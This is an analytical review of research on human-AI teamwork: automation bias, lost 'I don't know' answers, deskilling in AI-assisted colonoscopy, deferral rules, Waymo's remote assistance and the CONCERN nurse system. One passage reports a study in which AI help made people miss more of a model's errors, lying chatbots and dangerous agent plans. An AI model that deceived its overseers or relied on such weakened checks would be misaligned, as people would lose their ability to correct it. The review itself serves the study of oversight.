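Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini and over 420 members of the public on questions that ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deception. On the 952 questions in the final comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from a few people was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong. The researchers then used each side's confidence to choose between their answers, which raised accuracy to 69.3%. This gain of 0.4 points is about four questions and could easily be chance.

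They also tried to help people with 122 questions on which the model was least confident, by showing them its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The share that people answered correctly rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, a gain of 12 questions. Eight of the 12 were among the 46 that the model had got right. The other four were among the 76 it had got wrong, and that improvement was not statistically significant. People became more accurate mainly by adopting the model's correct answers, which a human-AI team could have taken directly from the model.

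Shi and colleagues found that AI help could make people worse at catching errors. In their study, 416 people checked AI systems' work, making 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They judged, for example, whether a chatbot was lying or an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which was the model's top answer. A third group used Gemini, which split each question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

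The table shows how often the most common answer among three people was right, before and after each kind of help.

| Help | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Question split into parts (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

The overall figures hardly moved because a large loss and a large gain nearly cancelled out. In 1,000 typical items, Sonnet alone would get 347 wrong. People working alone would get 127 of those right, but people who saw the candidate answers would get only about 71 right. They would also get about 48 more items right, but only among those Sonnet had already got right. A manager who looked only at people's average accuracy would miss that the help had removed over 40% of the corrections people could offer.

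People also missed more dangerous plans when they had help. Working alone, they recognised 89.7% of the dangerous plans. This fell to 81.2% when they saw candidate answers and 84.9% when the question was split into parts, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

These comparisons are observational. People signed up for separate studies, and it isn't clear from the records whether the researchers assigned them at random. However, if the people who got help had simply been less able, they would probably also have done worse on the items the model got right, and they did better on those. Shi and colleagues also sorted the items by the answer each model gave when working alone. On two of the eight sets of questions, that model could search the web while the version that helped people could not, so the advice people saw may have been different.

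The effect of help also varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions, where the helper had no web search. Shi and colleagues also tested rules for choosing automatically between people's answers and the model's, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and kind of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of using only people's answers or only the model's, whichever was more accurate.

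### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also respond to an unfamiliar question by declining to answer it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how having AI available affects this choice. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some, chosen at random, could see an AI's answer.

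The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the last four experiments, they showed people its recorded wrong answers. In some versions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for saying they didn't know.

| Experiment | Declined to answer: no AI | With AI | Answered correctly: no AI | With AI |
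|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI answer always shown, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

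Access to AI made people almost entirely unwilling to say they didn't know, and it made them more confident. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

When money was at stake, people asked the AI about slightly fewer questions (4.5 of the six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. By the figures in the table, six questions in the third experiment would cost a typical person without AI about 3 cents, and a person with AI about 36 cents. The effects of money and AI on declining to answer were largely independent, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money.

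The researchers argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them the right answers during the experiments. Someone whose phone usually answers film questions correctly has a fair reason to trust its answers. When the researchers put the questions to three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest ones but often got the others right. Trusting one of those models to the same degree might have raised people's scores. The experiments show how readily people stop answering "I don't know" when they have AI advice, but not how much harm this does when the AI is usually right.

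The effect matters for unfamiliar cases because admitting ignorance often leads people to consult a colleague or run another test. If people recognise their ignorance by finding nothing relevant in memory, as Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed, an AI's answer may interfere by giving them something to evaluate. Nobody has tested this explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues also consider that people may trust the AI, or may find it easier to commit to an answer when one is supplied.

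### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious questions, where people relied on them instead of going through the material.

Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidate answers and hid which one was the model's top answer, so order can't explain their results. When the top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test of lie detection and 16% in a test of judging conversations. Picking at random from at most three candidates would have been right at least a third of the time, so something about the wrong answer itself must have attracted people. The model's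 argument for it may have been more persuasive, or the mistake may be one that people also find natural.

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's output despite having evidence that should have led them to reject it. The film experiments provide some of the clearest evidence of it here, because they assigned access to AI at random. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the answers right, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. So for every 100 questions, there were at least 18 that people would have got right without AI but didn't with it. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, but probably not all.

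People don't always defer like this. Many of the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies stuck to wrong answers, but they were trained for the task and had answered before seeing the model's advice. The people in the film experiments often had no firm answer of their own and could read the AI's before writing anything. Such differences may explain much of the apparent conflict between studies that find too much trust in AI and studies that find too little.

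Fear of blame may also make people at work more likely to agree with an AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker says that an expert who overrules an AI and makes a mistake has to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem less risky. Judges may have felt the same about official bail recommendations. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people relied less on an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy.

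### When errors are rare

The model was often wrong in all these experiments, on about a third of the questions in the two large studies and almost always in the film experiments. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use, which makes each one harder to catch. As people come to trust a machine, they check it less carefully, which engineers call complacency.

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a doctor notices a sign that is ten times as common when a model is wrong as when it is right. If the model is wrong in one case in ten, the sign raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. If the model is wrong in one case in 1,000, the same sign raises the probability of an error to only about 1%, and the doctor is right to go along with the model in most such cases.

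The model's record, however, comes from ordinary cases. On an unfamiliar one it might be wrong half the time, and the warning sign would then raise the chance of an error to 91%. A doctor who relies on the overall record will dismiss a warning that deserved attention. The doctor has to notice that the case is unusual before discounting the record, and the model's confident answer doesn't indicate that it is.

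People also get little practice at spotting errors when errors are rare. Someone who checks 50 cases a day with a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will see an error about once every four working weeks. They may not find out that it was an error, so they have little chance to learn what the model's errors look like.

People may also stop searching for themselves when an AI helps them. In a 2022 study by Troya and others, doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes a shorter distance over the picture when an AI marked possible growths, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a growth. In a letter printed beside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors were waiting for the AI's markings instead of searching. More efficient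 searching could also shorten the distance, but it wouldn't explain the extra mistakes.

### Whether skill fades

If people search less while the AI is on, they may also search less well when it is off. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and others in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study in detail. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

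The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for 28 years on average. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

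Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other changes could plausibly explain the fall. The AI researcher Venet Osmani told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The two groups of patients also differed, but one difference makes the fall harder to explain. The later group had more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men.

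Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The gap is small enough to be chance. If it isn't, either the AI failed to make up for the doctors' loss of skill, or something else was lowering detection whether or not the AI was on.

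Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. If the effect Budzyń and colleagues report is real, some of that gap might exist because using AI had made doctors worse at working without it.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

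| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a growth. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a fall as large as the 31% estimated in the Polish study, but not against a fall of 24% or less. However, the studies counted different growths, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

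The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish doctors had fallen into a habit of waiting for the AI's markings, the habit might have carried over to days without AI, and would perhaps have faded once they stopped using it altogether. That would be a change of attention rather than a loss of skill. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar distinction between automation bias, which they describe as a failure at the bedside, and "skill reallocation", the slower process in which people practise a task less because a tool does it and turn their attention to other things.

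*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes another reassuring study, by Okumura and others in Japan. Over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations, doctors got no worse at working without AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at a single hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence on skill loss from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Outside medicine, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, by Conner-Simons, describes a month-long MIT study in which relying on AI made people worse at detecting fake news.

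Doctors most need their own skill to find growths that the AI doesn't mark. Levartovsky and Kopylov are particularly concerned about serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to find. The Polish researchers didn't count these lesions, and they agree that the loss could be greater for them. In the Japanese study, the stronger doctors got better at finding these too. But an overall detection rate doesn't separate the growths an AI would have marked from those it would have missed, so a doctor could get worse at finding the second kind without much change in the total.

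## Ways to bring human judgement in on unfamiliar cases

A person's sense that a case is odd is useful only if it can affect the decision. An organisation can build a model that refers some cases to a person, use software that detects signs of worry in its staff, or have a person judge each case before seeing the model's answer. These methods differ mainly in who or what has to notice that the case is unusual.

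### When the model asks for help

A model defers when it hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest rule is to defer whenever the model is unsure, but this ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer takes into account both the model's uncertainty and how well the person is likely to do. David Madras and others worked on an early version in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer each case. Both learn from past cases labelled with the right answer and the expert's answer.

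If asking the expert has a cost, the model should hand over case $x$ when

$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - c > P(\text{model right} \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for consulting a person, on a scale where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. Suppose $c$ is 0.05, so 20 consultations are as bad as one mistake. If a doctor has an 85% chance of reading a scan correctly and the model has a 70% chance, the model should pass the scan to the doctor, because 85% minus the 5% penalty is 80%, which is more than 70%. If the doctor's chance is only 60%, the model should keep the scan, even though it has a 30% chance of being wrong.

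The rule works only if both estimates are right, and on strange inputs they may be badly wrong. Suppose a model is 97% confident about a group of strange scans but gets only half of them right, while a doctor would get 80% right. After subtracting 5 points for the cost of asking, the doctor's score is 75%, still above the model's true 50%, so the scans should go to the doctor. But if the rule uses the model's confidence, it compares 75% with 97% and leaves the scans with the model. Even a doctor who was always right would score only 95% after the cost of asking, so the rule would never send these scans to a doctor. In 100 such scans, the model would make 50 mistakes and the doctor would make 20.

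A rejector can learn from past cases where the classifier tends to fail, instead of relying on the classifier's confidence score. But the rejector is also a trained model, so it has the same trouble with inputs unlike its training data. Developers can add a novelty detector, which will catch some of these inputs and miss others. The person's accuracy is also hard to estimate for a kind of case nobody has seen before.

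### Confidence that people can use

A model can also show its confidence on every case and let the person decide whether to follow its answer. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much this helps when the confidence is informative. They showed 110 people three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and asked which colour was the most common. People gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. Each person did this 100 times and was told the right answer each time.

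Each person got one of five simulated AIs at random. The second column shows the chance that the AI was more confident about a right answer than about a wrong one, so 50% means its confidence was useless for telling the two apart.

| AI's accuracy alone | Confidence higher when right | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
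| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People did much better with an AI whose confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI in the last row was the least accurate, but people who used it did better than those who used the AIs in the first three rows. This is possible because people can rely on their own judgement when the AI is wrong. If they could always tell when that AI was right, they would take its answer 55% of the time and use their own judgement, which was right about 57% of the time, for the other 45%. Their overall accuracy would be about 81%.

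The language models that Wang and Zhang tested scored between 70% and 83% on the same measure of confidence, depending on how the researchers asked. In the dots experiment, an AI that scored 76% on this measure raised people's accuracy to only three points above its own. Better confidence estimates may therefore help a lot, but they don't help people who are only guessing, because those people should follow the AI every time.

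All the animations were of the same kind, so people could learn what a given level of confidence meant and keep relying on it. In an unfamiliar situation, confidence may no longer match accuracy. The experiment shows the value of a good confidence signal, but a model that is confidently wrong about strange inputs doesn't provide one.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis on public roads get help from people every day. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo, the largest American operator, describes how its system works. When the car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at what the car's sensors show and answers, and the software can accept or reject the advice. Assistants don't steer the car, and they don't watch it between requests.

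In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. One person can cover that many cars only because most need no help at any given moment. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the system is to its limit. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often people step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

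The person who answers can also be wrong. Investigators at the NTSB, the US transport safety board, describe a Waymo car that stopped near a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The software had asked the right question, but the car should have stayed stopped. It followed dangerous advice, although all seven companies later assured the senator that their cars would ignore such advice.

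An AI system may make other mistakes without ever asking a person for help. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet, which was 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight freeway incidents in about five weeks, and three more after a software update meant to reduce them. It isn't clear whether any of these cars requested help, but mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request.

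### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the cars also send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked well in smaller power cuts.

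According to the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, so each car was mostly dealing with something it had been designed for. The number of simultaneous requests was unfamiliar, but no single car could detect it.

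Such a system can quickly fall behind when requests rise. Suppose 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. At 90 requests a minute, they keep up, and cars wait only seconds. At 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes for an answer. The stopped cars may also cause jams that lead to more requests.

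Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. Not all the stops were at dark traffic lights, and some were due to ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Its account of a March 2026 public hearing also includes harm that Waymo's filing leaves out. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

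Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, makes the related point that assisting each car independently was not enough, because some robotaxis were blocking others and somebody needed to work out which to move first.

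Deferral rules are usually applied to one case at a time, so they don't account for how busy the experts are. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a version that chooses among several experts and limits how many cases each receives. This can distribute the work sensibly, but an emergency may still require more experts than are available.

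Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in questions from its cars about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. People can now make one judgement about the whole area instead of answering hundreds of separate questions. This is much faster, although a mistake about the area would affect every car in it. It also solves a problem Waymo had in November 2026, when it paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

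### Reading worry from nurses' charts

A hospital can draw on nurses' judgement before a model flags a case for human review, because the nurses may already be worried. Their worry is a useful warning sign, but it often doesn't reach anyone who can act on it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that nurses type their concerns into electronic records, where colleagues rarely read them. With paper charts, a nurse could draw attention to a concern by circling a number in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front.

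The CONCERN early-warning system, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), looks for signs of worry in nurses' actions. Nurses who are concerned about a patient may take the patient's blood pressure more often, or when no check is due, according to CU Anschutz, the medical campus where one of the developers works. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system uses the frequency and timing of these entries to produce a risk score every hour. The whole care team sees the patient marked green, yellow or red.

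The nurse doesn't have to explain the worry, or even decide to report it. The system also doesn't need to have learned a particular disease's pattern, so in principle it could flag an illness that is new to both the nurse and the software.

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information such patterns contain, using the records of 63,285 intensive-care patients in the United States. Between 36 and 12 hours before the outcome, staff recorded blood pressure about 35 times for patients who went on to die or have a cardiac arrest, and 22 times for those who left hospital alive. They wrote the same number of notes for both groups.

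They then compared three ways of predicting which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest.

| What the model used | Share of these patients it flagged | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| How often staff made observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

Counting observations worked about as well as a standard score based on the vital signs recorded, and combining the two worked best. The comparison somewhat favours the counts, because the standard score used fixed points while the other two models learned their weights from data. Even the best model missed almost three-quarters of the patients it was meant to identify. Staff probably took some of the extra measurements because doctors ordered them or hospital rules required them for patients already known to be very ill, so the counts don't reflect hunches alone.

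### The CONCERN trial

Sarah Rossetti, Patricia Dykes and others reported a randomised trial of CONCERN in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, the trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two American healthcare systems. The researchers randomly assigned whole units either to use CONCERN or to carry on as usual.

In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. If the system caused this difference, it prevented one death for every 250 patients. Peter Liu, who summarised the trial for doctors, gives an adjusted reduction of about 36% in the risk of death at any given time in hospital, with a margin of error from 22% to 47%. Patients' stays were also about a tenth shorter. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN)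 Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths and length of stay among its outcomes, so the researchers didn't pick them after seeing the results.

This is strong evidence because it measures what happened to patients, not just how well a score predicts. It is less clear which part of the system helped. Wan and colleagues point out that the training, how the hospitals introduced the system and the display's design may all have contributed. Staff could also see whether their unit had the display, and simply having it may have made them more attentive. A trial could separate these effects by giving every unit the same display and training but basing the score on nurses' charting in only half of them.

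The trial compared all patients, so it doesn't show whether CONCERN works as well for unfamiliar illnesses as for common ones. The system also depends on nurses being worried about a patient and having time to act on that worry. On an understaffed ward, a worried nurse may take fewer measurements than usual, and the score could then look reassuring when patients are most at risk.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

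If a person looks at every case anyway, the organisation can have them record their own answer before they see the model's, then make a final decision after seeing both. Answering first gives them a chance to notice something odd before they see the model's explanation. They can also record "I don't know", which people in the film experiments almost stopped saying once they had an AI's answer.

The answer a doctor gives before seeing the model's is useful even if the doctor later changes it. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether the doctor agreed with the model or just gave in to it. The hospital can also use it to count how often the doctor was right when the model was wrong, and how often the final decision kept the doctor's correct answer. If the two answers differ, the hospital can ask a colleague who has seen neither.

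In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw candidate answers caught far fewer of the model's mistakes than people working alone. Having people record their own answer before they see the candidates might help them catch many of the mistakes they would otherwise miss, but only if they keep a correct answer after seeing a persuasive wrong one.

They may also keep answers that they should give up. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies judged first and often kept wrong answers when the model was right. The people in the dots experiment were more willing to change their answers. Even those whose AI gave useless confidence figures improved from 57% to 67% accuracy, about the same as the AI. Unlike the doctors, they had no professional opinion to defend, and they learned the right answer after every attempt, so they could soon see that the AI was usually more accurate than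 they were.

Everyone in both sets of studies judged the cases before seeing the advice, so the studies can't show how much the order matters. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign people to see the advice before or after they answer, and use the same cases for both groups.

Human judgement also takes time. At three minutes per case, a person needs 50 hours to judge 1,000 cases. If the model decides all but 5% of them, the person needs two and a half hours.

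### Training people to spot anomalies

Judging first helps with unfamiliar cases only if the person notices what is odd about them. Instructions can make a large difference to whether they do. Most radiologists missed a large breast tumour when they were checking only for lung cancer, but hardly any did when researchers asked them to look more widely. Those instructions applied only to the task at hand, so the result doesn't show that a training course would have a lasting effect. A wider search may also take longer and produce more false alarms.

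Training built on experts' cues has a different limit because it prepares people for dangers that are already known. The course based on the newborn-unit interviews, for example, teaches nurses the signs of sepsis. It is widely used, but that doesn't show that nurses who take it catch more sick babies, let alone babies with an illness that nobody has described. For illnesses like that, practice on many normal cases seems more promising, because it sharpens people's sense of what to expect. This follows from the theory and from what doctors report about their gut feelings, and it would be worth testing directly.

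An organisation could also train people to check a model's answers by planting mistakes in them. When a model is rarely wrong, the person checking it may go weeks without seeing a real error. One planted error a day would give them 20 in four working weeks, with immediate feedback on each. But people may learn to spot only the planted kind, much as image networks trained on one distortion failed on others. Trainers would need to keep changing the errors and test people on a kind they had not practised.

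### Choosing between the arrangements

| | Model asks for help | Software reads staff's worry | Person judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the novelty | The model | A member of staff, who need not explain it | The person judging the case |
| Time available | As long as the system can safely wait | Usually hours | Enough for a full judgement before each decision |
| Cases one person can cover | Many, unless requests arrive together | Only those already in their care | Few, because they judge every one |
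| Typical failure | The model is confidently wrong and never asks | Nobody is worried, or nobody has time to act on it | The person misses the oddity or keeps a wrong answer |

Asking for help suits work that has many routine cases and a safe way to wait. A car at a traffic light that is out can usually wait a few seconds, but one that is about to hit something can't, so it needs a safe response that doesn't depend on anyone's help. Li and Steyvers suggest that a small model could pass the cases it is unsure about to a larger one. People would then get fewer requests, though the larger model may share the smaller one's blind spots.

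Reading worry from charts suits settings where skilled people are already watching and trouble develops over hours. It adds little to their workload, but it wouldn't work for a robotaxi, because nobody is watching the road. Having people judge first takes the most time, so it best suits decisions that are few, serious and not urgent.

An organisation can also combine handovers by the model with random checks by a person. Suppose a model decides 950 of every 1,000 cases itself and hands over the rest. If a person judges a random 50 of those 950 without seeing the model's answers, the organisation can estimate how often the model should have handed over a case but didn't. If 2% of the cases the model decided were confident mistakes, the sample would contain one on average. A sample this size helps measure common failures but would miss most rare ones. If a strange kind of case turned up once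 in 1,000 and the model never handed it over, the person would see about one in 19 of them.
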